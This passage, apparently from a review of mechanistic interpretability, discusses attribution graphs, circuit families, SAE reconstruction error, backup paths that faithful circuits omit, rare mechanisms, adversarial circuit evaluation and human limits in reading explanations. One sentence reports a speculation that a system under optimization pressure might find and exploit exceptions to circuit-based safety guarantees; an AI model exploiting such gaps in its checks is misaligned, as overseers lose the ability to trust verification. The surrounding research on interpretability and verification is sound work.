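Both scores describe the graph rather than what happens when someone changes the model, so neither is the same as $F$. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also removed features from the model, one at a time, on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, but predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

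### How large are the graphs?

Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, and lowers completeness by about 20%. Edges connect pairs of nodes, so keeping a tenth of the nodes would by itself leave about a hundredth of the edges.

For another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues compare four settings:

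| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. As with task circuits, the last few points take the most nodes to gain. An attribution graph with 55 nodes is small, since pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

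Even graphs of this size often don't lead to an understanding of the prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published case studies are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, but it is a good reason not to judge the method by its best examples.

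### What carries over to the next prompt

Attribution graphs for different prompts also share one part, the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,844 hours. They argue that this is justified because each transcoder is trained once and reused for all later graphs.

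In arithmetic, part of an explanation can be reused across many prompts. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some features that track the approximate size of the sum and others that track its last digit. One of the last-digit features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 100 fit this pattern, so the same feature can appear in the explanations of all 100.

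Ameisen and colleagues mapped the connections among the 2,931 features that were prominent on these 10,000 problems in the research model. A separate 55-node graph for each problem would list 550,000 nodes in total.

A shared map is harder to make for language in general. The weights between a transcoder's features are the same for every prompt, but many large weights connect features that are never active together, so those weights never affect the output. Scaling each weight by how often both features are active together removes many of these connections, but it can also hide important ones in which one feature keeps another inactive.

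Feature splitting can also make features too specific to share across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. The splitting seemed to get worse as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder may explain each prompt more completely but produce explanations that are less useful for other prompts.

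Researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". This restores some generality, but different prompts may activate different members of the same group.

### Families of prompts

If explanations of single prompts often resemble one another, a few might be enough for a whole task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this on the indirect-object task in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They wrote 3,000 prompts using 15 different wordings and both orders of the names (as in "Anna and Mark had lunch" and "Mark and Anna had lunch").

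Their method explains attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. It starts from the components that directly promote the right name. If one of these is an attention head, the method removes the signals that contribute most to the head's attention to a token, one at a time, until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the search on the components that sent them.

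Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt that the model got right, then compared circuits by their Jaccard distance:

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two identical circuits have a distance of 0, and two with nothing in common have a distance of 1. The results differed between models:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate families, one for each order of the names.
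- In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither division was sharp. Circuits for the same template were nearly as far apart as circuits from the dataset as a whole.

Franco and colleagues represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that family. GPT-2 small might therefore need two explanations for this task instead of one or 3,000. Gemma is closer to needing one per prompt, at least if we divide the prompts by template.

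A representative is the most typical circuit in its family, but it may not reproduce the model's behaviour on the rest of the family. The families also depend on how finely we describe the circuits. They were most distinct when each edge included the direction of its signal, and less distinct when the comparison used only components or plain edges. Two prompts can therefore share a circuit at one level of detail but not at another.

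### Do different circuits mean different computations?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* questions whether structural differences between circuits matter. The study used a single copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixed control set. Three separate searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

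The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and in every model with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. The higher edge counts for rare tokens are therefore weak evidence that copying them takes more computation.

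Repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits too. The search removes edges one at a time, and if several are interchangeable, a tiny difference in their scores can decide which one stays. Some of the variation between prompts may come from the search rather than the model.

The tests detected real differences in both structure and computation in six small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. But they could miss very small effects, and they did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

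This is compatible with the families that Franco and colleagues found, since their circuits differed most clearly at the level of individual signals. Their prompts also varied in wording and word order rather than token frequency, and two prompts that put the names in different orders could easily require different steps. To find out, someone would have to run one family's circuit on the other's prompts and see whether it still worked.

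Such a test should keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this could raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested this way is effectively much larger than its reported size.

### Two circuits that share 96 edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for circuits that were as different from each other as possible. After finding one for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it penalized the next search for reusing that circuit's edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

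The study found 20 good circuits with little overlap. It also found one with only three edges. None of those edges was indispensable, since the search still found another good circuit when it couldn't use a given edge.

These circuits passed an unusual test. It set edges outside the circuit to zero instead of to values from a contrasting prompt, and it only required a circuit to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. An $F$ of 1 would require the circuit to match the size of the model's preference.

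In the same experiment, removing only the first circuit's edges from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are very important, or the second circuit stops working when the model's other edges are active. In both cases, the second circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that the full model relies on it.

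The two studies' different findings about whether circuits have a common core can both be correct, because only one study penalized overlap between circuits. Without that penalty, a search may keep finding the same edges even though other sets would also pass, so a core that appears in most searches needn't be part of every possible circuit.

### Is there still a correct number of parts?

Suppose a model reaches an answer by three parallel routes of ten edges each. The routes share no edges, and any one of them is enough. The correct number of edges then depends on the question. The smallest sufficient circuit has ten edges, the model uses thirty in total, and zero edges appear in all three of the smallest circuits.

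The smallest circuit can therefore have a definite size even when it isn't unique. Here that size is ten, whichever route the search finds. But we can't read the circuit it finds as a list of the parts the model used, or assume that a difference between two such lists reflects a difference between the two prompts.

How small an explanation can be also depends heavily on the test it has to pass. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, three edges can be enough to choose the right name when all the others carry zeros, but reaching an $F$ of 0.95 took 16,000 edges in Elimadi's standard model. If the model really runs all three routes in the example, an explanation that has to match its intermediate steps would need all three.

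*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it could miss a route that the model uses and the search rarely finds.

### Longer prompts

Longer prompts tend to produce larger attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*, which presents their software for building these graphs, that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so doubling the length of a prompt can quadruple the number of possible edges.

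Much of this growth comes from describing every token separately. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before passing them to an SAE. They give the example of a ten-turn conversation with 250 tokens, analysed at four layers with 128 features each:

$$250 \times 4 \times 128 = 128{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 4 \times 128 = 5{,}120$$

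The first figure is the number of candidate nodes with one set of features per token, and the second is the number with one set per turn. Both are for the same conversation, so we can't use a difference of this kind to judge how complex the conversation is.

Averaging features over a turn loses detail. When a language model had to pick which of ten texts matched a list of features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with the best selection of per-token features. But turn-averaged features described a turn's general character, such as its topic and style, more fully, winning 88% of comparisons on that measure. Which is better depends on whether we want to explain a particular word or the whole response.

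Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing a request to complying, and finally to repeating itself. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, with about 110,000 edges. That's far more than the 55 nodes for the acronym, even though both graphs kept 80% of the influence. The models and dictionaries differ, so we can't attribute the gap to the conversation alone.

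Graphs that keep the same share of influence aren't necessarily equally faithful. Der and colleagues measured unpruned graphs and found that both the completeness and replacement scores rose as conversations got longer, but they haven't established why. A comparison of graph sizes across conversation lengths should therefore hold one of these scores constant.

### Harder prompts

There is much less evidence about difficulty. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a classifier to predict whether a step was correct using statistics of its graph, including the number of features left after pruning.

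The classifier ranked a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one 92% of the time on arithmetic, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On word problems from the GSM8K dataset, the figures were 70% and 63%. The total number of active features differed clearly between correct and incorrect steps on GSM8K, so the size of a graph carries some information about the computation.

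However, size was only one of many statistics, and removing the group that included the feature count and the model's confidence in its output lowered the score on arithmetic only from 92% to 90%. The patterns also didn't transfer well between kinds of problems. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on word problems, not much better than guessing, so probably no single graph size indicates an error.

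An incorrect step isn't necessarily a difficult one. Zhao and colleagues varied difficulty by using arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and their classifier kept its advantage at all three levels. But they did not test whether the graphs grow with the number of operators. Problems with more operators are also longer, so larger graphs wouldn't be enough to show that difficulty was the cause. A fair test would compare how many nodes are needed to reach the same completeness on prompts of the same length but different difficulty.

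## What can a short explanation leave out?

Every circuit and attribution graph described so far omits most of the model. This is harmless if the omitted parts don't affect the behaviour, but the usual scores can stay high even when they do. An explanation may leave out the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, a backup path, a mechanism that rarely acts, or a signal too weak to affect the reconstruction error much.

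### The error that larger dictionaries don't remove

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of this error they could predict from the activation itself. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error:

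$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

When an SAE's dictionary is missing a feature, the resulting error is a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation is $x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$, with the two directions at right angles, and the dictionary contains only $d_1$. The error is then $a_2 d_2$, which a linear map can compute exactly by projecting $x$ onto $d_2$. Nonlinear error must come from something else, such as features that the SAE activates wrongly, or structure in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions.

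The linear maps accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained.

Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with about the same number of active features (L0). Larger dictionaries had less linear error than smaller ones, but about as much nonlinear error in the middle layers and slightly less in other layers. SAEs with a higher L0 had less nonlinear error. If that pattern holds, enlarging the dictionary can't fully make up for having few active features.

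For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, the unexplained share of the variance follows

$$0.186 + 2.708\,D^{-0.317},$$

a fit that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quote in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey. The formula gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 22% for one of about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. As Shi and colleagues point out, this limit is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries anyone measured, and nobody has proved that other methods couldn't beat it.

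Larger SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Because the error's size is predictable, an adaptive budget could in principle give those tokens more features in advance. Engels and colleagues didn't test this, and extra features would help only if the dictionary contained suitable ones.

When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the model regained lost performance roughly in proportion to the size of the error. But the nonlinear error is harder to describe in features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and the features from the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable.

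A slower method of choosing features from the same dictionary, at the same L0, cut the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so an explanation that covers several layers might recover some of what a single-layer explanation misses.

Researchers can report the unexplained share along with a short explanation, as they do with error nodes in attribution graphs. But Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities, including missing variance, influence that passes through error nodes, and the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation. These quantities have different denominators, so a figure for one can't be used for another.

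### When 99.96% explained leaves a third unexplained

The share of variance that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct can understate what it leaves out. Language models often produce "massive activations", a few extremely large values that occur mainly at certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models studied. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which raises its score even if it reconstructs the rest of the activation poorly.

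If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w}.$$

For example, if $w$ is 0.99 and the reported unexplained share is 0.3%, the SAE leaves 30% of the remaining variance unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 0.999, and the unexplained share of the remaining variance is around 890 times the reported share. SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

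Massive activations also distort lists of important features. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different sets of features. Within each set, the features' other components cancel, and removing one feature upsets that cancellation. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run. A short explanation built from the "most important" features could therefore consist mostly of features specific to one training run.

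Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, this reduced the error in the rest of the activation by 34% for Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% for the other models they tested. Even in Qwen, about 22% of the remaining variance would still be unexplained.

An average over tokens can hide a similar failure. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared standard SAEs with ones that score features by an activation's direction, not its length. Both explained about the same variance overall, but on the longest quarter of activations the standard SAE did worse than always guessing that quarter's average. Separate scores for groups of tokens would expose this problem.

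### Why a faithful circuit can omit a backup path

An explanation can also reproduce the model's output perfectly while omitting parts the model uses. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. Suppose two edges, $A_1$ and $A_2$, feed into a node $B$, and each carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

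- In an AND gate, $B$ is active only if both edges carry 1.
- In an OR gate, one is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, $B$ is the sum of the two.

Researchers also call ablation with values from a corrupted prompt "noising". "Denoising" does the reverse and gives an edge its clean value while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt. The table shows what happens to $B$:

| Gate | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
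|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Most methods of finding circuits use noising, and noising one edge of an OR gate doesn't change the gate's output as long as the other edge is intact. A search that removes edges one at a time will therefore drop whichever of $A_1$ and $A_2$ it tests first and keep the other, because removing both would switch $B$ off. $B$ is still 1, so $F$ is unchanged and the circuit has one fewer edge. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge of each OR gate.

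A short explanation can leave out one of two paths that produce the same behaviour. If an engineer tries to remove the behaviour by disabling only the path in the explanation, it will continue through the other one.

Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, can miss both edges of an OR gate. Patching either edge alone has no effect, so neither gets a high score. In that case, at least, the circuit's low faithfulness would show that something is missing.

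Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. They checked this classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing one edge made little difference for OR gates. For AND gates, it did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates, it did much less damage than removing two.

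They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from noising alone, but removing the combined-search circuits from the model did more damage, so they contained more of what the model relied on. They also varied less between random seeds. With one search method and 1,000 edges, two circuits for the indirect-object task differed on about 90 fewer edges on average.

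The classification works only if the two searches find circuits of similar size, because otherwise some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that equal faithfulness makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better. This is expected if $F$ can't detect a missing backup, so a report on a circuit should also include the effect of removing the circuit.

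Testing parts one at a time can also leave unneeded parts in an explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with three components, one that computes $x_2$ and two that each compute $x_1$. Their outputs are combined by exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$, but removing only one copy changes it. A search that removes one component at a time therefore keeps all three, although the smallest circuit contains only the component that computes $x_2$.

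### A mechanism that acts on 1 input in 1,000

Suppose a model gets its answers from mechanism A, except on 1 input in 1,000, where mechanism B overrides A and reverses the answer. An explanation that contains only A fails on that input but matches the model on the other 999, so its average score is 0.999 if a match scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

A small test set probably won't reveal the problem. The chance that 200 random prompts include none of the rare inputs is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. A researcher would need 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, they could easily mistake a single failure among thousands of successes for noise.

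An adaptive budget seems like the natural solution, since the rare input needs a longer explanation than the others. Say that A takes 20 features to describe and B takes another 10, and that B's features are weak enough to fall below the common threshold for reconstruction. Four rules then give these results:

| Rule | Features, ordinary input | Features, rare input | Average | Is B included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
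| Fixed, $k = 20$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | No |
| Fixed, $k = 30$ | 30 | 30 | 30 | Only if its features score among the top 30 |
| Adaptive, by reconstruction error | 20 | 20 | 20 | No |
| Adaptive, by output | 20 | 30 | 20.01 | Yes |

The last rule adds the most influential remaining features until the explanation gives the same answer as the model. On the rare input, A alone gives the wrong answer, so the rule continues until it has included B. This adds only 0.01 features per input on average, while a fixed budget needs at least 10 more on every input. An adaptive budget can therefore include B with very few extra features on average, but only if the rule that sets the budget responds to B.

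Reconstruction error doesn't respond to B in this example, and neither would a rating of the text's complexity, like the one AdaptiveK uses, if the trigger for B were a single ordinary word. The rule that checks the output works only if someone applies it to a rare input. It can help when each prompt gets its own explanation, but not when one circuit explains a whole task and none of the prompts used to find that circuit trigger B.

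The dictionary must also contain B's features, because an explanation can't include a feature that the SAE hasn't learned, however large the budget. If B's features are rare, it is doubtful that the SAE has learned them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

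### Searching for inputs on which the explanation fails

There is some evidence that real circuits omit mechanisms of this kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. The first chooses the indirect object of a sentence. The second completes a range of years with a later year, and the third names the next parameter in a description of a Python function. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and compared the circuit's predictions with the model's on all million pairs. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions:

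| Circuit | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The prompts on which the indirect-object circuit did worst often involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. That would be a real example of mechanism B, though they don't identify those parts.

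Some bad cases don't point to a hidden mechanism. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the function-parameter circuit used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In those pairs, the circuit predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The researchers also paired clean and corrupted prompts much more freely than the original studies did, which may have raised the divergences. By contrast, the later-year circuit agreed with the model on the most likely answer even in its ten worst cases.

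They also calculated how many random samples it takes to put a reliable upper bound on a high percentile. Bounding the 99th percentile with 99% confidence and a margin of 0.5 percentage points takes 1,736 samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236. Even the second bound wouldn't cover the worst thousandth of inputs, where the failures in the example above would be.

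Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that anyone using circuits for guarantees or in safety-critical applications has to account for the model's behaviour on all inputs. They speculate that a system under pressure to optimize might find and exploit any exceptions.

A mathematical proof can replace sampling for small models. Hadad and colleagues use software that checks whether a circuit stays within a set distance of the model on every input in a neighbourhood, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. They compared this with a search that tests the same condition only on sampled images:

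| Dataset | Parts, sampled | Parts, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the proved circuits hold throughout their neighbourhoods by construction. They are only 2 to 26% larger than the sampled ones, so in these models a few extra parts were enough to make a fragile explanation reliable. But proving a circuit takes much longer than sampling one, about 50 minutes compared with a quarter of a second for CIFAR-10. Current verification software can't handle the largest models, and a proof about the neighbourhoods of chosen images doesn't cover a rare trigger outside them.

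*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee about the dataset used to find a circuit, and its method works with any search algorithm. It reports that the resulting circuits are smaller and work better on unfamiliar data. A more reliable explanation therefore doesn't always need to be longer, perhaps because an ordinary search also includes parts that matter only for a few unusual examples.

### Small signals with large effects

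Squared error weights each part of an activation according to its size, whether or not the model or a researcher needs that part. Deshpande proves that two SAEs with equal error and equal L0 can preserve different information, using two inputs with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One SAE reconstructs the first as $(1.5, 0)$ and the second exactly, while the other reconstructs the first exactly and the second as $(0, 1.5)$. Each SAE distorts what a predictor could read from a different coordinate.

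Deshpande also compares the cost of leaving out a direction under squared error with its cost for linear readouts. If $s$ is the strength of the signal along that direction and $c$ reflects how strongly the readout penalizes large weights, the costs are

$$\text{squared error: } s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{readouts: } \left(\frac{s^2}{s^2 + c}\right)^2.$$

Take a strong direction with $s^2 = 100$, a weak one with $s^2 = 1$, and $c = 1$. Leaving out the strong direction adds 100 times as much loss as leaving out the weak one under squared error, but only about four times as much for readouts (0.98 compared with 0.25). If the readouts that depend on the weak direction matter more than four times as much to the researcher, it is better to keep the weak direction. These formulas apply to a simplified problem without sparse features, so they explain the incentive but don't predict what a particular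 SAE will keep.

In Deshpande's experiments on GPT-2 small, SAEs trained to protect readouts preserved 67 to 69% of randomly chosen readouts noticeably better than ordinary SAEs did, but 9 to 10% noticeably worse. The model's predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original with the new SAEs than with ordinary ones, but its accuracy on the indirect-object task was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. A test on ordinary text would have missed this loss, so it can't replace a test of the behaviour being explained.

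A signal can also be strong overall but consist of many weak parts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers an activation with one clear cue, such as a keyword, and a second signal spread evenly over $n$ directions. TopK keeps the cue as long as it is stronger than most of the other parts. Of the spread-out signal, it captures at most a share of roughly

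$$\frac{k \log n}{n}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 32$, that is about 22%. The explanation would feature the keyword prominently and omit most of the other signal, even if the model's behaviour depended on that signal. No small set of directions stands out in the signal, so this kind of explanation would need hundreds of features to include most of it.

A report by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, gives the most striking evidence that a small component can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each word or word piece in a model's vocabulary, based on how strongly a change in the activation affects the chance of producing it. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a sum of at most 16 of these directions and a remainder. The sum typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variance.

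Gurnee and colleagues swapped the small part of one concept's representation for the corresponding part of a second concept's. The second concept then appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, it appeared in only 5%. The result comes from a company's own models, and nobody seems to have replicated it. The researchers also didn't test whether an SAE would miss the small part.

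An explanation can also include many concepts that barely affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Training on outputs can therefore free space in the dictionary for signals that matter, although the result depends on which outputs the researcher includes.

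Other studies also find that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better model behaviour. *ReSAE* (2026) trains each SAE only on what a linear prediction from an earlier layer misses. These SAEs explained less variance than standard ones, but the model predicted text better when their reconstructions replaced its activations at several layers at once. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used 15 SAEs to try to repair a known fault in a model of galaxies by changing its activations. The repairs recovered between 26% and 75% of the lost signal, and the SAEs with the best reconstructions weren't reliably the most useful. Retraining an SAE with a different random seed changed the result by up to 18 percentage points, and 13 of the 15 SAEs did worse than a single direction computed by subtracting one average activation from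 another.

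## How much explanation can a reader use?

Adding back what a short explanation omits makes it longer, and the main argument for a fixed limit is that a person can follow only so much. A complicated input may give the model more to represent, but it doesn't give the reader more memory or time. Someone who can follow 20 concepts but receives 200 will probably skim them, and may learn less about the model than from 20 well-chosen ones. Keeping the average length low doesn't solve this, because the longest explanations can still be too long to follow.

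### About four things at a time

The usual evidence for such a limit comes from research on short-term memory. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. Cowan (2000) reviewed later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* and concluded that the limit is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. A chunk is a group of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with anything else in use. For example, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but four chunks to someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

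Not all researchers accept four as a general limit. Cowan lists seven competing views, including the view that no general limit exists. The limit also varies with the material. Studies cited in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* found that people could hold about eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

Cowan's estimates also exclude experiments in which the material stays visible, because people can then look back at it instead of holding it all in memory. An attribution graph stays on the screen, so a person can use one with more than four nodes. The more relevant limit may be how many parts a reader can consider together. Halford and colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. Participants completed descriptions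 of interactions using bar graphs. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so inexperience with difficult material is unlikely to explain the results.

Readers don't run into this limit if they can understand each feature separately, but they may at a step of a circuit where five features jointly determine a sixth. This suggests limiting the number of parts a reader has to combine in one step, not the length of the whole explanation. If 64 features were divided into four groups, each with four subgroups of four features, a reader could work through them all without comparing more than four items at a time.

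Readers may find it harder to remember how the parts of an explanation connect than to remember the parts themselves. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which people made more errors as lists of words got longer, but mostly confused words from the same list and rarely chose words that weren't on it. Someone who has read a long attribution graph might similarly remember the features but mix up which one influenced which.

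### Rules, pictures and apartments

Several controlled studies, unlike memory experiments, involve explanations. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to use lists of rules that predicted which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change to the alien's situation would alter it.

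Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, and that of extra lines in only one. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have made up for the difficulty by taking longer.

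Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's definition appeared inside the rules than when it had a name and a separate definition. Grouping a graph's features under new names may therefore not make it simpler to read. A name takes time to learn and saves time only when the reader meets it again, much as the savings from an SAE's dictionary outweigh its size only over enough tokens. The named concepts in this study appeared in the rules only twice each, so names might save time in longer explanations.

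*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested explanations of image classifiers with 125 people. Participants saw an image and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see in the image. The explanation converted these ticks into a score for each of four classes. A separate group saw example images instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted |
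|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The study used only images for which the explanations, given the correct ticks, predicted the model's answer, so the errors came from the readers. Readers took nearly three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions didn't improve.

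The study recommends using fewer than 32 concepts. This is sensible, but 32 was also the longest list tested, and the results don't suggest a sudden drop at that point. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths and accuracies, 21% preferred 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

A fixed $k$ in an SAE wouldn't enforce such a limit, because it applies to each token and layer separately. Gao and colleagues chose TopK for other reasons, such as easier comparisons between SAEs. They say that giving every token exactly $k$ features is "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to limit the average number of features per token.

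Even a short explanation can mislead its readers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Participants who saw two weights best guessed what the model would predict, while those who saw eight did worse than even those who saw none.

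Seeing the weights didn't help people notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The exception was an experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout.

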